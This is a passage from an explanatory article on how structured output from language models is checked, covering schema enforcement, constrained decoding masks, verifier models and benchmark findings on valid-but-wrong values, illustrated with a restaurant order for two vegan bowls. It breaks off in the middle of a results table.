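# Schema checks, verifier models and retries with feedback: how the output of language models is checked

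## What can an output be checked against?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Until recently, a person nearly always read the output. Now it often goes to another program, which books a table, charges a card or runs a database query without anyone reading the text first. Such programs usually check the output before they act on it. Some checks test whether it has the right form, while others use a second model to judge whether it does what the user wanted. If a check fails, the program commonly asks the first model, called the *generator*, to try again, sometimes with a note on what went wrong.

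Most components of a system may be unable to process natural language, according to *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024). A generator that has to work with them therefore needs to produce structured output, which is text that code can split into labelled parts by fixed rules. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for programmers, describes how developers used to combine open-source tools, prompts and repeated requests until they got the right format. LangChain, a widely used framework for building on language models, first shipped tools that parsed the output and later added others that work by trial and error, such as RetryWithErrorOutputParser.

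### JSON and schemas

The usual format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation). *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) lists its few building blocks: numbers, strings (text in quotation marks), true and false, null (no value), arrays (ordered lists in square brackets) and objects (pairs of names and values in braces). Objects and arrays can contain other objects and arrays, so JSON can hold almost any record.

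The same data can be written as JSON in different ways. Droettboom gives two records for George Washington. One has a single name field, a birthday in words and the address on one line. The other has separate first and last names, the date as 1732-02-22, and an address split into street, city, state and country. Both are valid JSON, but a program written for one will fail on the other. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the form an output must take, including its fields, their types, and the values and ranges it allows. A *schema check* tests whether an output fits its schema, either after generation or during it. Checking during generation is called constrained decoding, and it rules out every token that would break the schema before the generator picks the next one. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, for instance, a developer supplies a schema and no longer has to worry about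 a missing field or an invented category.

Developers often write their schemas in JSON Schema, a language that is not yet a formal internet standard. *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, a page from the Internet Engineering Task Force, shows that the organization approved a working group for the language only on 30 April 2026. The group's request to publish a proposed standard is due at the end of May 2027.

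### When the object is wrong

Li (2026) points out in *When JSON Is Not Enough* that an object that reaches a shop's or a bank's systems may reserve stock, charge money or start a process on which someone's safety depends. A well-formed object with the wrong content is worse than a malformed one, which at least makes the receiving program stop.

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, call this a silent error and measured how common it is. They trained two very small models to turn pizza orders into structured form and tested them on 1,357 orders written by people. When the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, wrote its orders as JSON, it got 81.6% right. It refused 3.2%, and another 0.3% were unreadable, so the calling program could detect these failures and ask again. The remaining 14.9% were readable and plausible but did not match what the customer had said. Models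 of this size make more mistakes than large ones, so the 14.9% is no guide to a commercial system. The more interesting result is that silent errors outnumbered unreadable outputs by about fifty to one.

It is unsettled who pays for a silent error. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when someone has an AI make a purchase and the purchase goes wrong. Google's payment protocol for AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions for a user) records the information each party had, which is useful in a dispute. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol doesn't help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve.

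### An order for two bowls

Suppose a customer tells a restaurant's ordering assistant: "I'm allergic to peanuts. Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The second sentence is a test case from Li's benchmark of restaurant orders, and the allergy belongs to a different customer in the same benchmark. The restaurant's schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "items": {
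      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "item":     { "type": "string" },
          "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
          "add":      { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
        },
        "required": ["item", "quantity", "add"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "allergies": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
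  },
  "required": ["items", "allergies"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In words: an order is a list of items plus a list of allergies. Every item has a name, a whole-number quantity of at least one, and a list of additions, which may be empty. Nothing else may appear. The right object for this customer splits the two bowls, because they differ:

```json
{
  "items": [
    { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"] },
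    { "item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": [] }
  ],
  "allergies": ["peanut"]
}
```

### Four kinds of check

Checks differ most in what they take as input. Let *y* be the output, *x* the request plus any text it refers to, and *D* the restaurant's data (the menu, ingredients and opening hours). Each check returns accept or reject.

A schema check is a test S(*y*) that uses only the output once the developer has fixed the schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) is a working draft that its editors say is not ready to replace the versions in wide use. It defines a schema as a set of rules that sort inputs into those that belong and those that don't, and it forbids any rule to depend on "third factors" besides the schema and the input. The draft adds that a check can query outside data, but that such a check lies outside the specification.

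That outside check is a *code rule*, R(*y*, *D*), a test that the schema doesn't cover but ordinary code can perform, such as looking an item up in the menu. Droettboom expects any sufficiently complex format to need one. A schema is data and can't contain arbitrary code, so it can't express some relations between the parts of an object. A programmer has to write the tests for those relations in a general-purpose language.

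Neither test uses the customer's words. To check the output against them, the restaurant needs V(*x*, *y*), which compares the output with the request. Because the request is in free-form language, the comparison is usually made by a *verifier*, a language model that judges whether the output is right for the task. The verifier needs both the request and the output, and the two are available together less often than one might expect. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an AI shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In that case the bank has *y* and much of *D* but lacks the *x* it would need for the comparison.

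The remaining option is to run the output and check the result. This suits program code and database queries, where a trial run takes little effort and may reveal an error that nobody would find by reading. A restaurant order is harder to test this way, because running it means placing it. The restaurant would need a test mode, or an ordering system that can reject an order before charging anyone.

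Because S(*y*) does not depend on *x*, a schema check gives the same result for an object whatever the customer asked for. An object with two bowls, both with avocado, is wrong for the customer above but right (allergies aside) for one who said "two vegan bowls with avocado". A schema strict enough to reject it for the first customer would also reject it for the second. A schema can therefore safely exclude only objects that would be wrong for every customer. The same holds for R(*y*, *D*), unless the stored data include something about this particular customer.

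### Five faulty orders

Here are five ways in which the generator could get the order wrong, with the checks that could notice each.

| Fault | In the object | Checks that could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in words | `"quantity": "two"` | Schema check |
| Addition not on the menu | `"add": ["guacamole"]` | Code rule with the menu |
| Avocado on both bowls | `"quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]` | Verifier |
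| Allergy dropped | `"allergies": []` | Verifier; a code rule if the restaurant has the allergy on file |
| Outdated menu | The right object, on a day when the kitchen has stopped serving avocado | Code rule with today's menu; running the order |

The quantity is easy to check because the schema requires an integer and "two" is a string. Even "2" in quotation marks would fail, just as "42" fails in Droettboom's tutorial where a schema requires a number. But if the generator had put both bowls on one line, with avocado, and written the quantity as "two", correcting only the type would produce the third fault in the table, which passes the schema check. Li recorded this third fault in output from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with a schema in force.

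Guacamole passes the schema because the schema accepts any string as an addition. A verifier might reject it, but if it is given only the request, it has no information that this kitchen serves avocado only in slices. The addition has to be checked against the menu, and that lookup is best done in code.

The dropped allergy is the worst of the five. An empty allergy list is correct for most customers, so the schema has to allow it. The omission also defeats other checks. A careful restaurant would have a code rule that compares the allergies in the order with the ingredients of each dish, but with an empty list the rule finds no conflict and accepts the order. To catch the error, a person or a model has to go back to what the customer said, or the restaurant must already have the allergy in a customer profile that code can read.

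When the menu is outdated, checking the order against the request reveals no mistake, because the generator filled in the order faithfully from the menu it had. A verifier that reads the same menu will accept the order, and so will a code rule that looks items up in an old copy. Only newer information can expose the error, either from the current menu or from the kitchen's system when it rejects the order. Submitting the order would not catch the avocado on both bowls, however, because the kitchen would simply make them.

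A schema check can catch some errors that would otherwise need a code rule. JSON Schema's `enum` keyword restricts a value to a fixed list. If the restaurant replaces "any string" with a list of every addition it sells, guacamole becomes an error of form and the schema check rejects it. This fits the rule about what a schema may exclude, since an addition that the kitchen doesn't serve is wrong for every customer. OpenAI accepts at most 1,000 such values across a whole schema, which is enough for a bowl restaurant but not for a supermarket. Someone also has to regenerate the list whenever the menu changes. Even an up-to-date list can't show that this customer wanted avocado on one bowl only. OpenAI warns in its guide that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes".

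### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. In a made-up example, a generator handles 1,000 orders and gets 800 right, and a check then sorts the outputs as follows.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 720 | 50 |
| Check rejects | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

The *true accept rate* is the share of right outputs that the check accepts, here 720 of 800, or 90%. The *false accept rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 50 of 200, or 25%. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are right, here 720 of 770, or about 94%. Precision matters to a customer who receives an order. The true accept rate matters to whoever pays for the retries, because the model needlessly redoes every right order that the check rejects.

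Precision depends on the generator as well as on the check. If *p* is the share of the generator's outputs that are right, *t* the true accept rate and *f* the false accept rate, then

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A worse generator might get only 400 of the 1,000 orders right. If the same check still accepts 90% of the right ones (360) and 25% of the wrong ones (150), its precision falls to 360 of 510, about 71%. A precision figure therefore means little without the generator's own success rate, *p*. A check that accepts everything has a precision of exactly *p*, so a useful check must have a higher precision than that.

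All three measures require someone to know which outputs were right. That isn't known in a live ordering system, so the figures come from tests where people set the right answers beforehand, such as the pizza orders. The simplest check on those orders accepts anything that parses as an order. Every right order passes, so the true accept rate is 100%. Wrong outputs, counting refusals, make up 18.4% of all outputs. Wrong outputs that pass make up 14.9% of all outputs, so the false accept rate is about 81%. Precision is just under 85%, against 81.6% with no check, and nearly all of that gain comes from rejecting the model's refusals.

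## How does a schema check work, and what does it guarantee?

The restaurant can apply its schema after the generator has finished writing or while it is still writing. Checking afterwards needs no special software. The developer puts the schema in the prompt, asks for JSON, and has ordinary code parse the reply and compare it with the schema. The generator may still add text around the JSON object or leave out a field, so the code must handle both.

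JSON mode is stricter. It limits the output to valid JSON but doesn't specify which fields the output must contain. The object `{"order": "two bowls"}` would pass, although the restaurant's program couldn't use it. OpenAI now suggests JSON mode only for older models such as GPT-4 Turbo. In its help page *JSON mode*, the model-hosting company Baseten recommends enforcing a full schema in most production systems. It also warns that one model it hosts, Muse Spark Open, accepts the JSON-mode setting but doesn't constrain the output.

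Full enforcement applies the whole schema through constrained decoding. OpenAI released it in August 2024. Anthropic released a public beta in November 2025 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and made it generally available in February 2026.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared these arrangements by having more than twenty models turn 995 emails, such as sick-leave notes and equipment requests, into JSON. GPT-4o wrote the emails, and the researchers checked them by hand. The totals below cover all the models.

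| Arrangement | Fully correct objects | No usable object |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and example in the prompt, parsed afterwards | 7,791 | 1,597 |
| JSON mode, structure not described in the prompt | 2,271 | 726 |
| JSON mode, same prompt as in the first row | 6,800 | 445 |
| Schema enforced, structure not described in the prompt | 6,129 | 135 |
| Schema enforced, same prompt as in the first row | 7,646 | 18 |

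Enforcement nearly eliminated unusable output, but the number of fully correct objects fell slightly. (Microsoft's small Phi-3 models caused the unusually high 1,597.) Enforcing a schema without describing it in the prompt (fourth row) reduced the number of correct objects by about 1,500, because ruling out illegal tokens gives the generator little information about what belongs in each field.

### From a schema to a mask

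The software that does the constraining, often called an engine, first compiles the schema into a *grammar*: a set of rules that produce every text the schema allows and no other. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes one such conversion. An object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, an array becomes a rule that can repeat itself, and a choice between types becomes a branch. For one line of the restaurant's order, the rules look roughly like this:

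```
LINE  →  {"item": STRING, "quantity": INTEGER, "add": [ADDS]}
ADDS  →  (nothing)  |  LIST
LIST  →  STRING  |  STRING, LIST
```

Compiling takes time. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes on his blog, gave this as the reason why the first request with a new schema is slow. After that, the engine and the generator go through the same loop for every token, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out as a short algorithm:

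1. The engine works out from the text so far where in the grammar the output stands, for instance just after `"quantity": `.
2. It lists the tokens that can legally come next. This list is the *mask*.
3. The generator computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a schema.
4. The engine removes the illegal tokens, and the software rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one.
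5. The software picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to the first step, until it picks the token that ends the text.

If *p*(*t*) is the generator's probability for token *t*, and *Z* is the total probability of all legal tokens, the new probability is *p*(*t*)/*Z* for a legal token and zero for any other.

Some engines save time where the grammar allows only one continuation. After the name of a dish, for example, the text `"quantity":` has to follow, so the engine can insert it without running the generator. In tests by Geng and colleagues, this let the engine Guidance produce tokens about twice as fast as the same model did without constraints.

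### A number from nowhere

Suppose a customer writes, "Vegan bowls for the team, please," and gives no number. The generator reaches the quantity field, where the schema requires a whole number of at least one. With made-up probabilities, and only five tokens in play, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Before the mask | Legal? | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `null` | 0.70 | No | 0 |
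| `"` (the start of a string such as "unknown") | 0.18 | No | 0 |
| `1` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.50 |
| `2` | 0.03 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `6` | 0.03 | Yes | 0.25 |

Here *Z* is 0.12, so each legal token becomes about eight times as likely. The generator had put 88% of its probability on tokens that would not give a number. After the mask, the order always contains a number, and half the time it is 1. When it is 1, the finished object is identical to one from a customer who asked for a single bowl. Without the mask, the generator would most likely have written `null`, and a schema check afterwards would have caught it.

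A developer can prevent this by having the schema accept `null`, meaning "unknown", as well as a number. *Z* then rises to 0.82, and `null` gets a probability of about 0.85. SubQ's guide to structured outputs suggests a fallback such as 0 for an amount that doesn't apply, because required fields need a value even when the input lacks one. That works only where 0 can't be a real answer. Leaving the field out may not be possible. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, the company's Java library marks every field of a developer's class as required, even one the developer has labelled optional.

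### The wrong dish

The mask checks only one token ahead, which can cause a different kind of mistake. For example, another restaurant's schema might restrict the item to the names on its menu. The menu has a "garden bowl", which is vegan, and a "vegan wrap". A customer asks for a vegan bowl. The generator starts with "vegan" 90% of the time and "garden" 10% of the time. After "vegan", it continues with "bowl" 98% of the time and "wrap" 2% of the time. After "garden", it always writes "bowl".

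Both first words are legal, so the mask blocks neither. But if the generator writes "vegan", "bowl" becomes illegal and only "wrap" is left. The customer gets a wrap 90% of the time.

With a check afterwards instead of a mask, the generator writes "vegan bowl" 88.2% of the time, "garden bowl" 10% and "vegan wrap" 1.8%. The check rejects every "vegan bowl", and 85% of the orders it accepts are for the right dish. But the restaurant would need more than eight attempts on average to get an order through. A case study on the JSON Schema project's website calls such retry loops expensive, slow and unreliable. That criticism is fair, but in this example retrying is more accurate than masking.

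*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the ideal as the generator's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the legal ones. Sampling from it exactly is intractable in general, but several methods approximate it. The numbers above were chosen to make the effect large. When Lee and colleagues measured how much masking hurt real models, the average effect was small, as the last part of this section explains.

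### What the guarantee covers

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* guarantees valid JSON that matches the schema if the response contains no refusal and nothing interrupts the generation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also make broader claims. OpenAI tells developers that they needn't validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses, and Anthropic describes its enforced output as always valid.

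Interruptions matter because the mask ensures only that the text so far could still become a legal object. If the generator reaches its token limit after `{"items": [{"item": "veg`, the result is useless even though every token was legal. Sanders mentioned a rare but serious version of this, in which the model gets stuck in a loop of technically valid output. Refusals are easier to handle because OpenAI returns them in a separate field, which lets a program distinguish them from orders.

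The guarantee also covers only the parts of JSON Schema that a provider supports. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and on the length of strings as things that Claude's schema mode can't enforce. The restaurant's schema contains `"minimum": 1`, but because that rule isn't enforced, the model could still produce an order for zero bowls, or for minus three.

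Anthropic's libraries handle the unsupported rule differently depending on the programming language. The Java library rejects the schema before sending it. The Python library rewrites the schema into a form the service accepts, then validates the response. The Python developer therefore still has a check on the minimum, but it runs after generation, and the response can fail it. SubQ advises developers to validate the parsed object in their own program whatever the provider promises. This is the better advice, since the extra check takes almost no time.

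### How much of JSON Schema the engines support

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real projects and tried six engines on most of them. They measured the share of schemas each engine accepted and the share for which it then produced an object that fitted the schema. The table gives both shares for two groups of schemas from GitHub. The easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones have 100 to 500.

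| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: output fitted | Hard: accepted | Hard: output fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | – |

These figures date from January 2025, and the products have changed since. Anthropic's general release, for example, added support for more complex schemas. The open engines also ran with a very small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine came out best, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

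OpenAI rejected most schemas, but its output nearly always conformed to those it accepted. The open engines accepted far more schemas but failed more often. Outlines mostly failed by running out of time, because ordinary features such as `enum` and array length limits could take it up to ten minutes to process.

An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce it incorrectly. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of tests. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Some engines also blocked valid objects, Outlines in 16 categories and llama.cpp in 18. A second check can catch an invalid object, but it can't recover a correct answer that the engine kept the generator from writing.

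### Rules that involve more than one field

JSON Schema can make one field depend on another. With `if`, `then` and `else`, the restaurant could require an address whenever `delivery` is true. It could also use `oneOf` to accept either a delivery order or a table order, each with its own fields. But JSON Schema can't compare fields or do arithmetic with them, so it can't require that a total equal the sum of the quantities, or that a collection time come after the order time.

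Developers often write such rules with Pydantic, a Python library in which a class describes the record. Simple limits on a single field become part of the schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, for instance, used `Field(ge=0, le=9_999_999_999)` to restrict an answer to a range, and the engine enforced the range during generation. A Pydantic class can also contain functions that run on the finished object:

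```python
class Order(BaseModel):
    items: list[Item]
    total_bowls: int = Field(ge=1)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def total_matches(self):
        if sum(i.quantity for i in self.items) != self.total_bowls:
            raise ValueError("total_bowls does not match the items")
        return self
```

The function `total_matches` adds up the quantities and raises an error if their sum differs from the total. Because this rule is in code rather than in the schema, the mask does not enforce it. The order can therefore fail the check even when the schema is fully enforced, and the program needs a way to handle that failure, such as a retry that includes the error message.

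### Does a forced format harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models puzzles and school maths problems, and found that accuracy generally fell as the required output format became stricter. JSON mode did worst in most cases. On a puzzle called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names, they found that one cause was the order of the fields. Every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. The model generates text in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

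Other results in the same paper don't fit its main finding. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with a fully enforced schema, the model did better than in JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks. On the maths problems it scored 91.7%, against 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in free text. On Last Letter it also did better with the enforced schema than in free text.

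The best-known reply is *Say What You Mean*, by Kurt of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding and so had an interest in the outcome. Kurt found in the published data that one JSON-mode prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but did not describe a tool, name any fields or mention JSON. With a proper prompt, Llama 3 8B solved 73% of the Last Letter puzzles in unenforced JSON and 77% with the schema enforced. Geng and colleagues reused Kurt's prompts with a newer Llama model and found gains of zero to four points, depending on the engine and the task.

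Besides fixing the format, Kurt's schema accepted only answers of four capital letters, which gave the engine some information about the solution. Nguyen and colleagues tested the two effects separately on eleven open models. Restricting the answer to plausible values (four letters, or an integer from 0 to 999) helped more consistently than enforcing JSON alone, with gains of up to 17.4%.

They also proved that a mask can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer is legal. If the right answer has probability *p* without the mask, its probability with the mask is *p* divided by the product of the *Z* values along the way. No *Z* exceeds one, so the result is at least *p*. The vegan wrap example fits the theorem, since the right dish had a 10% chance both before and after the mask. But the theorem treats all wrong answers alike, while a restaurant would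 much rather get an order for a nonexistent "vegan bowl", which its program rejects, than a wrong order for a wrap, which its kitchen makes.

Lee and colleagues tested six open models with four formats, with and without a mask, to find where the losses come from when they occur. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask lowered them by 1.6. Most formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format without a mask, and some gained. But when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, an older format, one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and lost 59 points on maths. It did not have this problem with enforced JSON.

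In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found much larger losses. On hard maths problems, a JSON prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss in Haiku 4.5, and the different JSON formats may partly explain why. Lee's had fields for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's also required a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach and a verification of each step, and Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to replies that hit the token limit.

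GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget. Fan attributes this to a model close to the limit of its ability being unable to reason and produce output in a required format at the same time. On competition problems, even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, though that is a difference of seven answers out of 133.

The prompt and the layout of the schema now appear to be the main source of harm, and the mask a minor one. The remedy in all of these studies is broadly to let the generator reason before it fills in the fields. The version that takes the least compute puts a reasoning field ahead of the answer field. Another uses two calls, one to answer in free text and one to convert the answer to JSON. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the two-call method significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two, but used roughly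 twice as many tokens. Models with a built-in reasoning phase get a similar benefit in one call, though less reliably, with 43 combinations improving and 11 getting worse.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a single-pass method. The generator writes freely until it would normally stop, and then the engine starts enforcing the schema. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

Modes that leave the model no room to reason are best avoided. When Fan made GPT-4o mini answer hard maths problems through a function call, where it wrote only the field values, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

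A restaurant order needs far less reasoning than a maths competition, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction tasks. The generator may still be better at splitting two bowls into separate lines if it writes a sentence of reasoning first. That wouldn't be enough for the customer who gave no number, because the schema would still require an integer even if the generator noted in its reasoning that the quantity was missing.

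## Which errors pass a schema check?

An output has a *semantic error* if it is valid in form but wrong in content. For example, an order for one bowl fits the schema even if the customer never gave a number. The small models that took pizza orders made such errors far more often than they produced unreadable text. Several benchmarks from 2026 show the same pattern in much larger models.

### Correct form, wrong values

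In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the replies with a reference answer. The main part has 5,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. In one question, the model must say whether two film directors have the same nationality, and list both names and nationalities. Two smaller parts use 209 documents and 115 meetings, also given as text, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or follows speech. The prompt included the schema, but no engine enforced it. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it.

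The table gives the Wikipedia results for five of the models, as averages in which complex schemas count for more.

| Model | Valid objects | Values right | Objects fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

The median model produced valid objects 97.5% of the time. Models above 97% still got 17 to 25% of the values wrong. Singh and colleagues give that range as 17 to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which was well below 97%.

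A little of this gap comes from invalid objects, which score zero on all their values. For GPT-5.4 that part is negligible, because almost every object it wrote would have passed a schema check. About half of them still contained at least one value that didn't match.

Singh and colleagues sort the errors into five types, most of which a strict schema check can catch.

| Error | How common on the Wikipedia questions | Does a schema check catch it? |
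|---|---|---|
| Unreadable JSON | None in six models, 13.2% of outputs in GPT-OSS-20B | Yes |
| Readable JSON that breaks the schema | Under 3% of outputs in most models | Yes |
| Wrong value | 17 to 25% of values in models above 97% validity | No |
| Missing field | 0.4 to 14.7% of fields, counting all fields of an invalid object | Only if the schema requires the field |
| Right value, wrong type | About as common as invalid objects | Yes |

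Some of the values counted as wrong are harmless. Singh and colleagues counted a value as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so "First of December" failed where the reference had "December 1st", and so did a correct list in a different order. Other mismatches were real errors, as when the speakers in one meeting set a target age of 15 to 35 years and a model wrote 25 to 35. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score rises from 82.5% to 88.7%. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the reference records for the Wikipedia questions contained a mistake. The true error rate is therefore lower than the rate in the table, but it is unclear by how much.

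Longer and messier sources gave worse results. The best model got 67.2% of the values right on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings, whose transcripts average about 7,300 tokens. Enforcing the schema on the meetings made little difference. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### Results for newer models

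Interfaze, the company behind the benchmark, has since added later models to its *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, where its own model ranks eighth. Across all three kinds of source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced valid objects 99.3% of the time and got 78.7% of the values right. GPT-5.5 reached 97.8% and 79.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most values right, at 82.0%, with 96.6% valid objects. GPT-4.1, a much older model, got 78.3% of the values right. The score has improved so little over several generations of models that rewordings and faulty reference answers may account for much of the remaining gap. The restriction on reasoning probably also holds the newer models back.

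Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, tested still newer models under more generous conditions. The models worked as agents that could write and run code, and they had up to three hours for each document. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in the schema without a single error for 61 of 100 documents, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 59. Their scores for individual values were much higher, at 93.1% and 96.3%. (The score is F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous values.)

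Opus 5.5 scored 97.5% on the values in one group of 22 documents but got only 36% of the documents completely right. The gap is so large because these documents contain about 5,500 values each on average, which gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

A single oversight can also cause many errors. One document lists an investor's holdings, followed by several amendments. A note near the start says that an amendment marked "restatement" replaces all earlier tables. A system that overlooks the last restatement reports 181,170 for one holding instead of 164,865, and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong. Each wrong value is an ordinary name or number, so a schema check would accept them all.

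Zhang and colleagues generated the documents with code and made them harder until few or none of their trial systems could handle them perfectly, so the 61% is not an estimate for everyday paperwork. They also work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, which came third in the comparison with 56 documents.

### How enforcement moves the errors

If enforcement removes one kind of error without helping the generator produce the right content, the other kind should become more common. Tenckhoff and colleagues found this in their email test. With the schema and an example already in the prompt, enforcement nearly eliminated unusable outputs and cut missing fields and values from 2,879 to 1,169 across all models, but wrong values and superfluous fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

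Some of this increase comes from mistakes that weren't counted before because no program could read the outputs containing them. But faulty objects also rose from 473 to 555 for GPT-4o, which had rarely produced an unusable output before.

The change is clearest in the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, where 37% of faulty objects lacked a field without enforcement. With enforcement, none lacked a field and nearly all had a wrong value instead, but the total number of faulty objects fell from 790 to 605. The five larger DeepSeek-R1 models had almost no missing fields to begin with, and enforcement increased their faulty objects by 2 to 13%.

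In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a similar trade-off in three very small models that solved artificial puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but outputs that were both valid and right barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Most of the invalid outputs were replaced by errors that a schema check would miss, as outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

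Ray also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 faulty entries under enforcement, the duration was the only mistake. For example, one user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and got an entry for 180 minutes. The drop in accuracy is odd, because a mask shouldn't change much when the model's outputs already fit the schema. Something else probably changed too, such as the spacing, the order of the fields or the prompt. Still, no schema could exclude an error like the 180-minute entry, because another user might want a three-hour meeting.

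An AI agent that acts on a wrong but valid value usually fails to recover. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven older models on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In each task, Gurram secretly changed one argument of the agent's first call to a wrong but valid one, for instance Manchester instead of London. The agent saw the result and could have repeated the call with the right argument. Final answers were wrong in 52.4% of the tasks without the change and in 74.5% with it. This comparison understates the effect because many agents never made a working call. In 277 tasks, the agent succeeded without the change and the altered call ran without an error. With the change, the agent got 186 of these tasks wrong.

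Hostile text in an email or web page that the generator reads can also change the values while the form stays valid.

### Three hundred restaurant orders

The example of the two vegan bowls in the first section comes from OrderBench, Li's benchmark of restaurant orders. OrderBench is more useful here than the larger benchmarks because it separates dangerous errors from trivial ones.

The restaurant has seven dishes, each with its sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. For every order, the model must fill in the items, the customer's allergies and diet, and a status: accepted, in need of clarification, or rejected for safety. There are 300 orders, 30 in each of ten categories:

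- simple orders
- quantities and sizes
- things to leave out, such as onions
- changes that apply to only one of several items
- changes that apply to all of them
- dishes that are safe for an allergic customer, sometimes only without a certain ingredient
- dishes that conflict with an allergy
- dishes that conflict with a diet
- dishes that aren't on the menu
- additions that aren't available

Li ran four open models on every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the schema also enforced, for a total of 2,400 calls.

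An accepted order counts as right only if the dishes, quantities, sizes, changes, allergies and diet all match the reference. If the restaurant shouldn't accept the order, the object must have the right status, an empty list of items, and the right allergies and diet. Li separately counts *unsafe acceptances*, in which the model accepts an order that the kitchen can't make or the customer shouldn't eat.

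With enforcement, every object the four models produced was valid. The next two tables show how many were correct and how many were unsafe acceptances. Changes are in percentage points, and brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Right, prompt only | Right, schema enforced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | −1.7 (−5.0 to +1.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | +4.3 (−0.7 to +9.3) |
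| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | −0.7 (−3.3 to +2.0) |
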